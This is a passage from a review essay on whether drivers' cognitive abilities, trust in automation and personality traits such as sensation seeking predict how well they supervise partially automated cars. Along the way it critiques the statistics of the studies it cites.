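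This is plausible, and it fits the fact that most of the crashes involved a car visible only in the mirror. But if shutting out the road makes drivers inflexible, people who are good at switching tasks should do better, and scores on the trail making test did not predict success. The researchers think the test may have been too simple to show a link.

Strong inhibition may not itself be harmful, as other explanations are possible. People who try hard at laboratory tests may make few Flanker errors and also read the text more diligently because the experimenter asked them to. In that case the cause would be willingness to follow instructions, and these drivers might look up more often in their own cars. Alternatively, the tests may partly measure caution. A person who waits a moment before pressing a key makes fewer errors, but the same hesitation in traffic could use up the time needed to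 merge or brake.

The result may also be noise. One standard deviation on the Flanker test was only about two errors in 80 trials. In the stop-signal test, only 16 of the 64 trials required people to stop, so each person's stopping time was estimated from 16 attempts. Someone who can stop half the time could succeed anywhere from 4 to 12 times out of 16 by chance.

Eye tracking could help distinguish these explanations. If Schnebelen and colleagues are right, drivers with strong inhibition should look up later after the text ends and check their mirrors less. If caution is the cause, they should look up promptly but act late.

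### How strong is the evidence?

The chosen model correctly classified 80 of the 113 drivers (70.8%). More drivers succeeded than crashed, so always guessing success would have been right 55.8% of the time. The model improved on that by 15 percentage points, or 17 drivers. The researchers describe its accuracy as about 20 points above chance, which takes chance to be 50%.

Even that is probably too generous, because the researchers compared 32,767 models on the same drivers and kept one of the best. They tested each model by fitting it to 112 drivers, predicting the remaining one, and repeating this for every driver. This keeps a model from being tested on a driver it was fitted to, but it doesn't correct for picking among so many models. With all 15 measures and no search among models, the model made 45 errors, compared with 50 for always guessing success. The search reduced the errors to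 33. Some of this improvement may come from dropping useless measures and some from luck, but we can't tell from the study how much comes from each.

The researchers checked the chosen model against chance by shuffling its five measures among the drivers 10,000 times. None of the shuffled versions matched the real model. They typically made about 10 more errors, so even meaningless data reached an accuracy of about 62%. However, the researchers shuffled only the five measures they had already selected. If a model fitted to random data had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing this well, a search through 32,767 independent models would still find about three that did. The real models overlap heavily, so the true number would be much lower, but the researchers should have repeated the whole search on each shuffled set.

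Comparing one measure at a time gives little extra support. Among the tests, only Corsi blocks (p = 0.03) and stop-signal (p = 0.04) differed significantly between drivers who crashed and drivers who didn't. Neither difference would remain significant after correcting for 15 comparisons, which would require a p-value of about 0.003. If the measures were unrelated to one another and to crashing, two or more would reach significance about 17% of the time. The differences were also small. Drivers who didn't crash remembered just under one more square and took about 16 milliseconds longer to stop in the stop-signal test.

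A replication should apply the five measures, their weights and the cut-off exactly as published to new drivers. If the model's true accuracy is 71%, a study of about 80 drivers would have an 80% chance of showing that it predicts better than guessing that every driver will succeed. If the true accuracy is 62%, the study would need about 500 drivers for the same chance. The stop-signal test should have many more trials, and drivers who never respond should count as failures. The replication also needs to include at least one other kind of emergency, because success might not depend on memory in the same way when there is no car in the blind spot.

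The finding on working memory is the most likely to hold up. Three teams using different tests found some support for it, although they linked working memory to different outcomes (steady steering, awareness of traffic and avoiding a crash). I expect the effect to be modest. The finding on inhibition comes from one study and conflicts with what most researchers would have predicted.

### Do the same abilities help with long supervision?

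A driver supervising partial automation has to stay attentive for a long time while almost nothing happens. According to the review *Underload on the Road*, people's ability to spot rare events declines mainly in the first 15 minutes of watching and then levels off. The ability to resist this decline could be quite different from the ability to make sense of traffic in 5 seconds.

In the most direct test, *Vigilance, boredom proneness and detection time of a malfunction* (Körber, Schneider and Zimmermann, 2015), 23 people supervised partial automation for 24 minutes until the steering malfunctioned. Neither their scores on a test of sustained attention nor a measure of how easily they get bored predicted how soon they detected the malfunction. The researchers suspect that the way they measured detection may explain this. Each driver also had only one malfunction to detect, and a sample of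 23 is too small to detect anything but a strong relationship.

Larger studies outside driving are more encouraging. In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center had 85 people monitor automation to study cognitive lock-up, in which a person stays absorbed in one failure and responds late to the next. EHS Today's *Multi-Tasking and Working Memory* reports that cognitive lock-up was related to working memory and sustained attention. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people watch several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. *Paying Attention to Trust* cites their experiment as early evidence that attention control affects performance with automation, and describes the findings on working memory as mixed. But people watching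 several displays are busier than a driver on an empty motorway.

In *The Impact of Working Memory Capacity on Takeover Performance Among Older Drivers*, Yan, Wang and He (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use of driver assistance. Their 24 drivers supervised partial automation while repeating numbers they had just heard, and met four hazards without any takeover request. Older drivers with low working memory capacity controlled the car less steadily than the others. They also took over sooner, after an average of 80 seconds of automation, compared with 143 seconds for older drivers with high capacity and 158 seconds for younger drivers.

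Taking over early is a sensible way to deal with a limited ability, so it doesn't show that these drivers supervised badly. The low-capacity group also had only about four people, judging by the average ages that Yan and colleagues report. They count more than 1,100 observations as evidence about a difference between groups of a few people each, which makes the results look far more certain than they are.

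### Could a test screen drivers?

Peng and colleagues suggest that their findings could guide a quick test when older people renew their licences, and Yan and colleagues also recommend cognitive tests in licensing. Such tests could be short. *Our latest paper is now published in Human Factors*, a post from a Clemson University laboratory, describes three-minute measures of attention control that predict performance on complex tasks better than working memory does.

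The five-measure model is not accurate enough to screen drivers reliably. If a regulator had used it to decide which of the 113 drivers could have an automated car, the regulator would have rejected 43, including 13 who handled the takeover without a collision, and approved 70, including 20 who crashed. The collision rate among approved drivers would have been 29%, which is lower than the 44% for all drivers but still high.

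Screening would look worse still for less extreme emergencies. If 50 out of 1,000 drivers would crash in a given takeover and the model were as accurate as in the experiment, the results would be:

| | Would crash | Would not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the test | 30 | 196 |
| Passes the test | 20 | 754 |

Only 13% of the people who failed the test would have crashed, so the regulator would turn away more than six safe drivers for each unsafe one, and still approve 20 who would crash. These figures also hold only if the model does as well on new drivers, which is unlikely.

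Testing takeovers directly might work better. Chen and Zhao (2024) calculated takeover-time limits for different kinds of drivers. They say these limits separate safe from unsafe takeovers with more than 85% accuracy and could help regulators assess drivers. But because one takeover is a poor predictor of the next, an examiner would need to test each person several times, and the practice would change how they perform.

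A test with this many errors is easier to justify when a wrong result does little harm. Giving extra takeover practice to all 226 people who fail would waste some of the time of the 196 who didn't need it, whereas refusing them the system could take away a feature that helps some of them keep driving.

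## The disposition to trust automation and the tendency to complacency

A driver with an excellent memory can still hit a stopped lorry by not looking up in time. How often drivers look up may depend on how much they trust the car, and some people are ready to trust a machine before they have used it. If that readiness lasts, dealerships might be able to use a short questionnaire to identify the owners most likely to stop watching the road.

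Many experiments link trust to gaze, but most of them either measured how much people trusted one system on one day or deliberately changed their trust, so we can learn little from them about lasting differences between people.

### Three layers of trust

Most researchers define trust as an attitude rather than a behaviour, so a driver can trust a system and still watch the road. In *The More You Know*, Kraus (2019) adopts Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

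Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 studies in 2015 and sorted trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, before they encounter a particular system. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a 2023 review, lists age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on it. Situational trust varies with the circumstances, so the same driver may trust the car on a dry motorway and distrust it in roadworks. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience. Kraus splits it into what people believe before their first drive, for example because of advertising, and what they come to believe as they use the system.

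Suppose two people buy the same car with lane centring. One expects machines to break, while the other trusts them until they fail. The trusting buyer sees less reason to watch the road and looks at it less often. This buyer is then also less likely to see things that might lower their trust, such as the car drifting towards a lorry before correcting itself. When the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle, the trusting buyer is more likely to be looking at a phone, and has to look up and make sense of the scene before braking.

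Each of these links is imperfect, so general trust may correlate only weakly with takeover time. For example, general trust might correlate 0.5 with trust in the particular car, trust in the car 0.5 with looking away, and looking away 0.5 with takeover time. If general trust were related to takeover time only through these links, the two would correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13. Researchers would need around 500 drivers for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, and the simulator experiments on trust described below had between 30 and 47.

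### What the questionnaires ask

On the propensity to trust machines scale, people rate six statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement is that they usually trust machines until they have a reason not to, and another is that they mostly distrust machines.

Singh and colleagues published the complacency potential rating scale in 1993. They wrote 100 statements, kept 16 and tested those on 139 people. Respondents judge statements such as whether automatic landing has made flying safer and whether they would rather deposit money at a cash machine than with a cashier. Some items mention video recorders and library card catalogues. Most of the items are about whether automation is a good thing, but a pilot can be glad of automatic landing and still watch the instruments. The new drivers in He and Donmez's study reported more complacency about devices such as cash machines,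 but that does not mean they intended to check the car less.

In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) set out to replace the existing scale. They wrote ten statements about using and checking automation, mostly with busy people in mind, and gave them to 475 online workers along with the older scales. The statements split into two groups of five that were largely unrelated. The first group, alleviating workload, covers handing tasks over, such as the view that it makes sense to let an automated system do some of the work when life is busy. The second, monitoring, covers checking, such as the view that watching a system constantly is a waste of time, or that there is usually no need to pay it much attention while it runs.

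They also asked people how often they would check the automation if they were very busy in a self-driving car, an airliner on autopilot or another automated setting. The table compares the scales. Reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently people answer the items of one scale. Researchers usually want at least 0.7.

| Scale | Reliability | Correlation with propensity to trust | Correlation with intended checking |
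|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust machines | 0.89 | – | −0.15 |
| Complacency potential rating scale (1993) | 0.74 | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| Alleviating workload (2019) | 0.84 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Monitoring (2019) | 0.77 | 0.16 | −0.38 |

The 1993 scale performed poorly in the new sample. Singh and colleagues had found four subscales with reliabilities from 0.82 to 0.95, but three of the four now fell below 0.4, and neither a four-part nor a single-scale model fitted the answers. Merritt and colleagues had only 12 of the 16 items, and the original sample was small, so we can't attribute the poor results to the old technology alone. Still, the scale used in most research on complacency potential was almost unrelated to how often people said they would check.

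General trust was only a slightly better predictor of intended checking. Its correlation of −0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variance. People who readily trust machines like to hand work over to them, but they plan to check the machines nearly as often as other people do. Propensity to trust may matter more for whether drivers switch the assistance on than for what they do once it is on.

The new monitoring scale predicted intended checking even after Merritt and colleagues controlled for all the other scales. High scorers intended to check less, as the wording of the items makes clear, although one passage in the paper reverses the direction. The result is modest because the predictor and the outcome are nearly the same question. A person who agrees that watching automation wastes time will naturally say that they would watch it less. Merritt and colleagues did not measure actual checking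 and recommend testing the scale against it.

### Trust and where drivers look

*Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues, 2016) comes closest to testing whether disposition affects gaze. In a simulator, 35 people did a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. Those who trusted the automation more checked it less often, and those whose trust grew during the session came to check it less. The researchers compared gaze with dispositional, situational and learned trust separately. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) report in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* that higher trust of each kind was associated with less frequent checking.

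With 35 people, though, the size of any such link is very uncertain. A correlation of −0.35, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to −0.02.

*Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* reports a similar pattern for trust in one system. The more drivers said they trusted the car, the less they watched the road, the more they attended to a side task, and the calmer they were, as measured by sweat on the skin. However, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, cite two driving studies in which trust did not correlate with monitoring, along with three in which it did.

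Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, tested 30 young men who had never used driver assistance. Before driving, the men completed separate questionnaires on how much they trusted the automation and other people. They then had to brake for obstacles in a simple desktop simulator, first with full automation, then with none, then with partial automation. Trust in the automation did not reliably predict how much they watched the instruments, how well they told real hazards from false alarms, or how fast they braked.

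The braking responses of men who scored higher on trust in other people slowed more when they went from manual driving to partial automation (a correlation of 0.39). Tang and colleagues call this "social complacency", meaning that people who rely on others also rely on the car, even if they say they distrust it.

There are reasons to doubt this finding. A rank correlation on the same data was 0.34, which is not significant with 30 people. The finding is also one of 36 correlations between questionnaire scores and driving measures, and about two of those would be significant by chance alone. The men with higher scores for trusting people were also more neurotic and trusted the automation less, the opposite of what one would expect. Tang and colleagues explain this by saying that neurotic people carry their social wariness over to machines. That would make more sense if a high score meant wariness,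 in which case the slow drivers would be the distrustful ones. They also mention earlier work that found no significant link between a general readiness to trust and takeover response times.

### Changing trust with an introduction

Researchers can manipulate drivers' trust to show that it affects takeovers. Körber, Baseler and Bengler did this in 2018 with 40 people in a simulated car with conditional automation. Before a 17-minute motorway drive, some participants read or heard an introduction meant to raise their trust, and the others received one meant to lower it. During the drive they did a side task, and at one point had to take over to avoid a collision.

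Drivers in the high-trust group looked less at the road and more at the side task. They took over an average of 1.15 seconds later, and their minimum time to collision was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the low-trust group did. If each group had 20 people, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. According to the published summary, the high-trust group was also more likely to overrule the car in two situations where taking over was optional. This is odd and may be a wording error, since people who trust a system would normally leave it alone.

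A delay of 1.15 seconds is about three times the standard deviation that Radlmayr estimated for lasting differences between drivers (0.37 seconds). What drivers had learned about the car a few minutes earlier seems to have mattered more than their lasting traits. This is encouraging for safety, because carmakers can change how they introduce the car to buyers, but not the buyers' character.

The researchers created the difference in trust, so the experiment does not show that people with a trusting disposition take over later. We also can't be sure that trust slowed the drivers. The introductions had only a medium effect on reported trust but a large effect on takeovers. Some of the effect on takeovers may have come from what the low-trust group knew about the system's limits. Knowledge can speed up reactions without changing trust, as it did for new drivers who took Wang's training courses.

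### How trust moves during use

If trust changed little with experience, a person's initial attitude would matter for as long as they owned the car. In each of two simulator studies, with 31 and 47 participants, Kraus measured trust repeatedly during a single drive. They played a game on a tablet while the car overtook other vehicles by itself.

In the first study, people whose car never malfunctioned rated their trust at 4.9 out of 7 at the start and 5.7 after seven overtaking manoeuvres. In the other group, the car malfunctioned halfway through, and trust dropped from 5.7 to 5.1. It returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre and reached 6.0 by the last. The first takeover request caused a similar brief dip. In the second study, people who had learned beforehand why malfunctions happen, and had practised one, showed almost no dip.

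In all six groups across the two studies, people differed less in their trust at the end of the series than at the start. In the first study's malfunction group, for instance, the standard deviation fell from 1.07 to 0.88. This is expected if shared experience gradually replaces the expectations people bring with them. However, average trust was close to 6 on a 7-point scale by the end, which left the most trusting people little room to rise, and the last ratings used fewer questions than the first.

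Ebinger and colleagues tracked trust and gaze in 40 drivers who could watch videos while the car drove. For some of them, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds. These drivers' trust fell immediately, then recovered over several minutes. Their monitoring rose immediately, but settled again without such a gradual return.

Ayoub and colleagues found a different mismatch, between the trust people reported and their decisions to take over. They first showed 42 students ten videos in which an automated car either always coped or always failed, then 20 more in which it failed once, four times or six times. The students rated their trust on Holthausen's scale from *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, which asks about the situation just seen. These ratings soon matched the car's performance, whichever videos had come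 first, but the students' choices about whether to take over still depended on the opening ten. First impressions may therefore continue to affect people's actions after they stop affecting reported trust, although choosing "yes" during a paused video is very different from taking the wheel.

### People who use partial automation

The experiments so far mostly simulate conditional automation and use participants who have never owned a car with it. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023) instead surveyed 628 people who used partial automation at least once a month (*Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers*). They recruited respondents at Tesla charging stations in the Netherlands, through owners' forums and social media, and among Toyota employees. About four in five respondents used steering and speed assistance together at least weekly.

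They analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which estimates a network of relationships at once. Each path's coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome differs when the predictor is one standard deviation higher and the other predictors stay the same. The table gives the coefficients for the paths into trust and perceived safety, with those that are not statistically significant in brackets.

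| Characteristic | Perceived safety | Trust in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.41 | −0.18 |
| Being male | 0.24 | (0.07) |
| Age | (0.01) | (−0.04) |
| Distance driven in the past year | (0.00) | 0.13 |
| Past crashes causing injury | (0.06) | 0.26 |
| Car detects lane markings | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Car speeds up and slows down smoothly | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Trust then predicted how often people used the system (0.47), but perceived safety was not a significant predictor (0.24). In a simpler model without the driver and car characteristics, the coefficients were 0.44 for trust and 0.02 for perceived safety. So a driver's personality affects use mainly through trust, and the effect is small. For neuroticism, the tendency to be nervous and easily stressed, the effect through trust is −0.18 × 0.47, or about −0.08. For a car that detects lane markings well, it is 0.38 × 0.47, or about 0.18.

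These owners' trust seems to depend more on how the car behaves than on who they are. *Designing for Personality in Autonomous Vehicles* (Völkel, Schödel and Hussmann, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of trust in robots, which similarly found that the robots' design affected trust most and found little evidence that human characteristics did. But the owners in the survey rated their own cars, and a trusting person may rate the same lane centring more highly, so some of the car's apparent effect could be due to the owner's disposition.

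The survey can't settle this, because it had no measure of dispositional trust. The nearest item was about whether people were generally trusting, and Nordhoff and colleagues dropped it, along with the rest of its personality dimension, because it did not fit well with its partner question. They also left out people who rarely or never used the system, who are probably the least trusting owners, so the survey may understate how much wariness affects use. Because everyone answered only once, using the system could also have raised trust, rather than trust raising use.

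The link from trust to side tasks is doubtful. In the simpler model, its coefficient is 0.31, and trust and perceived safety together explain 9% of the variation in side tasks. For the fuller model, the paper reports two different values for the same path, 0.31 and −0.04, and says that the model explains 1.3% of the variation. A coefficient of 0.31 would normally explain much more than that, so −0.04 is probably correct. The fuller model's comparative fit index is also only 0.83, below the researchers' own minimum of 0.90 for an acceptable fit. In the raw data, the correlation between trust and side tasks was only 0.18.

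Trust did matter in owners' decisions to switch the system off. While 76% said they switched it off when they did not trust it, only 22% said they did so when they noticed they were getting sleepy.

### Does disposition survive weeks of use?

The next table sorts the evidence by the kind of trust each team studied.

| Research team or paper | Trust measured or changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Merritt and colleagues | General disposition | Intended checking |
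| Hergeth and colleagues | General disposition, and trust in the system | Gaze |
| Tang and colleagues | Trust in other people, and expectations of the system | Gaze and braking |
| *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* | Trust in one system | Gaze |
| Nordhoff and colleagues | Trust in the owner's car | Reported use and side tasks |
| Kraus | Trust in one system, shifted by malfunctions and takeover requests | Trust itself |
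| Ebinger and colleagues | Trust in one system, shifted by risk and failures | Gaze and takeovers |
| Ayoub and colleagues | Trust set in advance by videos | Stated takeover choices |
| Körber and colleagues (2018) | Trust set in advance by an introduction | Gaze and takeovers |

Only Merritt, Hergeth and Tang measured general characteristics of the person, and none of them followed people for more than one session. No study in the table combined a disposition scale with weeks of eye tracking in a car lent to participants. Kraus cites earlier studies in which trust in adaptive cruise control rose over the first days and weeks, but a rising average doesn't show whether the people who trusted it most at the start still did at the end.

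A simple calculation suggests what to expect if we treat disposition as imaginary prior experience. A wary owner starts as if they had seen one failure in 10 hours, and a trusting owner as if they had seen one in 100. Each then adds their real hours with the car, all without a failure.

| Hours without a failure | Wary owner expects one failure in | Trusting owner expects one failure in | Ratio |
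|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 100 hours | 10 |
| 20 | 30 hours | 120 hours | 4 |
| 90 | 100 hours | 190 hours | 1.9 |
| 400 | 410 hours | 500 hours | 1.2 |

Someone who uses the system for five hours a week reaches 20 hours in a month. By then the two owners' expectations are much closer, but the wary one still expects four times as many failures. After 400 hours, about a year and a half, hardly any difference remains. If real drivers learn at all like this, disposition should predict monitoring in the first weeks and then matter less. This would not be reassuring about safety, because the difference would fade as the wary owner came to expect as little trouble as the trusting one.

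The calculation assumes that both owners use the system equally. But a wary owner may switch it off after two uneasy trips and never get enough experience with it to change their mind. The effect of disposition would then last, as a difference in how much the two owners use the system. A trusting owner who seldom looks up may also miss small errors and count the hours in which they occurred as faultless.

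A study could test whether learned trust replaces disposition by measuring drivers' propensity to trust before they receive the car, then recording their gaze and their current trust in the car in the first and eighth weeks. If it does, the early score should stop predicting gaze by the eighth week, and should add nothing to a prediction based on current trust. For now, the most reasonable guess is that disposition has a small effect on monitoring at first and a smaller one later.

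### Complacency or sensible use of attention?

In aviation, complacency originally meant a state of mind in which a pilot feels satisfied, without good grounds, that all is well and stops being vigilant. Merritt and colleagues identify three parts in the newer definitions: a person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. Researchers disagree about how to establish that someone checks too little.

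Many researchers have counted people as complacent if they missed a failure or noticed it late. Merritt and colleagues call it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from an error, because complacency is supposed to explain the error. Chance also affects who notices a failure, since even a careful driver can be glancing at the mirror when the automation fails, and a careless one can happen to be looking ahead. The alternative is to compare people's rate of checking the automation with the best possible rate, but someone has to work out what that rate is.

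Complacency depends on what else the person has to do. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had other tasks at the same time monitored very reliable automation worse than less reliable automation. Reliability made no difference when monitoring was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey later pointed out that moving attention to the other tasks may be rational when the automation rarely fails.

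Suppose a driver assistance system fails to detect a hazard once every 1,000 hours, and a driver who is looking away crashes in one out of ten such cases. Someone who uses the system for 200 hours a year and never looks up would crash about once in 50 years. Some people might accept that risk so they can answer their messages. But a million such drivers would have 20,000 crashes a year, many of them involving people who never agreed to the risk. So drivers can check the road as often as seems reasonable to them and still check far too rarely for everyone else's safety.

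The driver also cannot know that the failure rate is one in 1,000 hours. After 200 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 67 hours (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is about three divided by the number of hours). To rule out a rate worse than one in 1,000 from experience alone, a driver would need 3,000 hours without a failure, or 15 years at 200 hours a year. Operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error, according to the review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*.

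Under partial automation, the argument that drivers who look away are allocating their attention sensibly is weak, because a few months without a problem is poor evidence that looking away is safe. But most of the gaze experiments simulated conditional automation, so participants who trusted the car and watched their screens were using it as intended and were not complacent in any useful sense. They might behave differently in a car that required them to supervise it.

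Drivers adjust their attention sensibly when they can see the danger. In two other drives, Ebinger and colleagues compared good weather with heavy rain, poor visibility and a car that wavered slightly towards the lane marking. They also told people that half their pay for the second, harder drive depended on how well they drove. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 out of 7, time spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%, and the number of times people took control rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per drive. Everyone had the easy drive first, but Ebinger and colleagues argue that practice would have raised trust, not lowered it.

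Rain and wavering are visible warnings, but a stationary lorry that the sensors have missed gives none until the driver looks up. The hard swerves show the limits of this adjustment. The car had left its lane twice without explanation, yet after some minutes of normal driving people trusted it as much as before and watched the road no more than they had at the start.

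## Sensation seeking and other personality traits

A driver bored by an empty motorway may pick up a phone even while half expecting the car to make a mistake. Another bored driver may switch the system off and overtake. Researchers have tried to predict such reactions from personality, especially from sensation seeking, which is the desire for novel and intense experiences and the willingness to take risks to have them.

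### What the questionnaires measure

The psychologist Marvin Zuckerman divided sensation seeking into four parts: a taste for physical thrills, a taste for new experiences, disinhibition (looking for excitement in wild parties, drinking and sex) and susceptibility to boredom. The Arnett inventory instead has 20 items about novelty and intensity, which people rate by how well each describes them. A total score combines traits that may affect the use of driver assistance differently. Someone who is easily bored should find supervising the system hard, while someone who loves speed should prefer to drive manually.

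Locus of control is the extent to which a person believes that outcomes depend on their own actions (internal) rather than on luck or circumstances (external). In one questionnaire, drivers rate whether a careful driver can prevent any accident (internal) and whether avoiding accidents is mainly a matter of luck (external). Impulsivity is the tendency to act without thinking ahead, and researchers usually measure it with self-ratings too.

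The Big Five are broad traits meant to cover most of personality:

- openness (curiosity and imagination)
- conscientiousness (thoroughness and self-discipline)
- extraversion (sociability and energy)
- agreeableness (trust and cooperation)
- neuroticism (proneness to worry and stress)

Driving researchers often use a ten-item personality questionnaire with only two questions per trait. It takes a minute, but two questions measure a trait imprecisely, which makes any real link with behaviour look weaker than it is.

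### Two predictions about sensation seekers

One prediction is that sensation seekers will misuse driver assistance because they find the remaining work too dull and turn their spare attention to something else. Another is that they will avoid it because driving is more exciting than being driven. *The leading role of personality in concerns about autonomous vehicles* cites earlier research linking sensation seeking to a stronger intention to use driver assistance and automated cars, as well as research suggesting that sensation seekers would rather have the controls themselves.

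Both predictions could be right, because one concerns how much drivers use the system and the other concerns how much they look away while using it. Suppose one driver uses the system for 150 hours a year and looks away 10% of the time, while a sensation seeker uses it for 50 hours and looks away 30% of the time. Both look away for 15 hours a year, but the sensation seeker would seem cautious in a study that measured only use and reckless in one that measured only gaze.

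In *The Relationship Between Sensation Seeking and Speed Choice in Road Environments*, Louw, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues had 35 people drive simulated roads manually, as if they were in a hurry. Those with higher sensation-seeking scores drove faster (a correlation of 0.63). The link was strongest where the roadside was harmless and weakest in towns where a pedestrian might step out, so sensation seekers seem to take more risks where the road looks safe. This suggests that the trait should show most in assisted driving on a quiet motorway, which looks very safe.

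### The test-track study behind the first prediction

Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) tested 18 experienced drivers on a track. Each driver followed a lead vehicle three times, once without assistance at an average gap of 2 seconds and twice with adaptive cruise control, which kept a gap of 1.4 or 2.4 seconds. While driving, they also did a secondary task that involved searching for items, and a hazard detection task.

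With cruise control on, drivers found more items per minute but responded more slowly to hazards. Both changes were larger among people who scored high on sensation seeking. Drivers also wandered more in their lane, especially the high scorers. All 18 drivers said they relied on the system to keep a safe distance.

In one drive, the researchers simulated a cruise control failure. Drivers with an external locus of control stepped in more slowly than those with an internal one. This may be because people who see events as outside their control are slower to decide that a problem is theirs to solve.

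These results fit the first prediction well, but they are weak evidence about cars now on sale. A study of 18 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.6 or larger, and the correlations found in small studies tend to be overestimates. Each driver also experienced only one failure, so luck strongly affected who was slow. The drivers still had to steer, whereas lane centring would remove most of the wandering and might free up even more attention.

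The researchers also assigned the secondary task, so participants didn't have to decide whether to take on a distraction, such as picking up a phone. Sensation seekers shifted more of their effort to the task once the car controlled its own speed, but this shows how people divided their attention when asked to do two things, which is not quite the same as misuse.

Locus of control predicts driving behaviour less reliably than sensation seeking does. Louw and colleagues found no consistent link between it and speed. In a postal survey answered by 2,064 drivers, both an internal locus of control and sensation seeking were associated with riskier driving. People who believe in their own control might therefore be quicker to intervene when a system fails but also more inclined to speed, which would make locus of control a poor predictor of overall safety.

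### Switching the automation off in fog

In a simulator experiment, 46 people used an automated car that was stuck behind a slow vehicle on a two-lane country road, in fog that hid oncoming traffic. The car did not overtake, but participants could switch the automation off and overtake themselves, which was dangerous. People who scored high on sensation seeking or impulsivity switched it off earlier. The researchers also tried three kinds of feedback from the automation, but the kind used made no difference.

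This supports part of the second prediction, since sensation seekers were quicker to take over from the driver assistance. But they may have been impatient rather than looking for a thrill. Impulsive people also often score high on sensation seeking, so it is hard to say which trait mattered. A head-on crash in a simulator cannot injure anyone, so some participants might have stayed behind the slow vehicle on a real road.

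The experiment shows a risk that research on inattention leaves out. These drivers took over unprompted, and may have been fully alert when they did. The danger came from taking over while the automation was working properly. A camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road would not have detected a problem.

### Who used Autopilot on a real road

In *The Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality*, Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg (2023) had 38 people aged 24 to 54 drive a Tesla Model S around a 24-kilometre course north of Berlin. None had used Autopilot or any other Level 2 system before. Before the drive, they heard what the system could and couldn't do and practised for about five minutes. On the course, they could use cruise control alone, add automatic steering, or drive by hand, and the researchers recorded what they did in six stretches of about two minutes each.

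Most of the drivers used all the assistance available. They had steering and speed control on together in 76% of the motorway stretches and 63% of the rural ones, and drove without either in only 5% and 13%, respectively.

More neurotic drivers used the automation less (a correlation of −0.40). The correlations for the other four traits were between −0.17 and 0.17, and none was significant. The neuroticism result fits the survey of partial automation users by Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, in which nervous people trusted their cars less. It is also plausible because a nervous person might hesitate to let an unfamiliar car steer.

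The correlation with neuroticism is uncertain. With 38 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to −0.09. Halama and colleagues tested six traits, including affinity for technology, and the p-value for neuroticism (0.010) is just above the 0.008 threshold that a correction for six tests would require. Use of automation also varied little. Participants drove only 21 of the 228 stretches without any automation, so if the researchers counted every kind of use, the correlation depends on what a few people did for a few minutes. Because everyone filled in the personality questionnaire after the drive, an uncomfortable hour in the Tesla could also have led some people to describe themselves as nervous.

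The study did not measure sensation seeking, so it can't test either prediction directly. Its results suggest that extraversion and openness, the two Big Five traits closest to a wish for excitement and novelty, are barely related to whether people try the system (correlations of −0.06 and −0.05). The study provides no evidence about misuse, because two experimenters sat in the car, asked questions throughout and were ready to correct the driver, which would discourage almost anyone from answering messages.

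### What people say they would do

Surveys reach far more people, but they mostly ask about cars that the respondents have never driven. *Intention to use a fully automated car* describes an online survey of 421 French drivers, 68% of whom accepted the idea of full automation. Attitudes to the technology and interest in using it in particular situations best predicted whether a driver intended to use such a car. Sensation seeking in driving came next, ahead of gender. This is some evidence that sensation seekers do not reject automation outright.

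The same survey asked about using the car while impaired, for example after drinking. According to *Intention to use a fully automated car*, almost 71% of drivers were interested, some of them even though they knew they would still be responsible for the car and its driving. That is intended misuse, and it seems far too common to be the mark of an unusual personality, because a trait that distinguishes only the top tenth of the population can't account for most of the interested drivers.

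Sensation seeking and interest in impaired driving both helped to predict the intention to use the car, but this doesn't mean that sensation seekers were the people most interested in driving drunk.

Thapa, Gabrhel and Mishra (2021), in *What are the factors determining user intentions to use AV while impaired?*, found nearly the opposite among 1,065 Czech residents, who were reluctant to use automated cars under the influence of alcohol, medicine or fatigue even though they viewed the cars favourably in general. Thapa and colleagues attribute this to distrust of the technology. Different questions could also explain part of the gap between the two surveys, because people can say they are "interested" in a car that drives itself perfectly without committing to use one.

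A third survey, of 447 people in Israel, shows how hard it can be to interpret results about sensation seeking. The paper concludes that sensation seekers accept self-driving cars less because they have an external locus of control and little desire for control. But the survey also found that people with these traits accepted such cars more, which should make sensation seekers more accepting.

Nordhoff and Lehtonen (2025), in *Examining the effect of personality on user acceptance of conditionally automated vehicles*, analysed survey answers from 9,339 drivers in nine countries to study the Big Five traits. The first column of figures in the table gives each trait's correlation with the intention to use conditional automation. The other two give coefficients for trust and for the wish to stay engaged with the driving, from a model that includes all five traits at once.

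| Trait | Intention to use | Trust | Wish to stay engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
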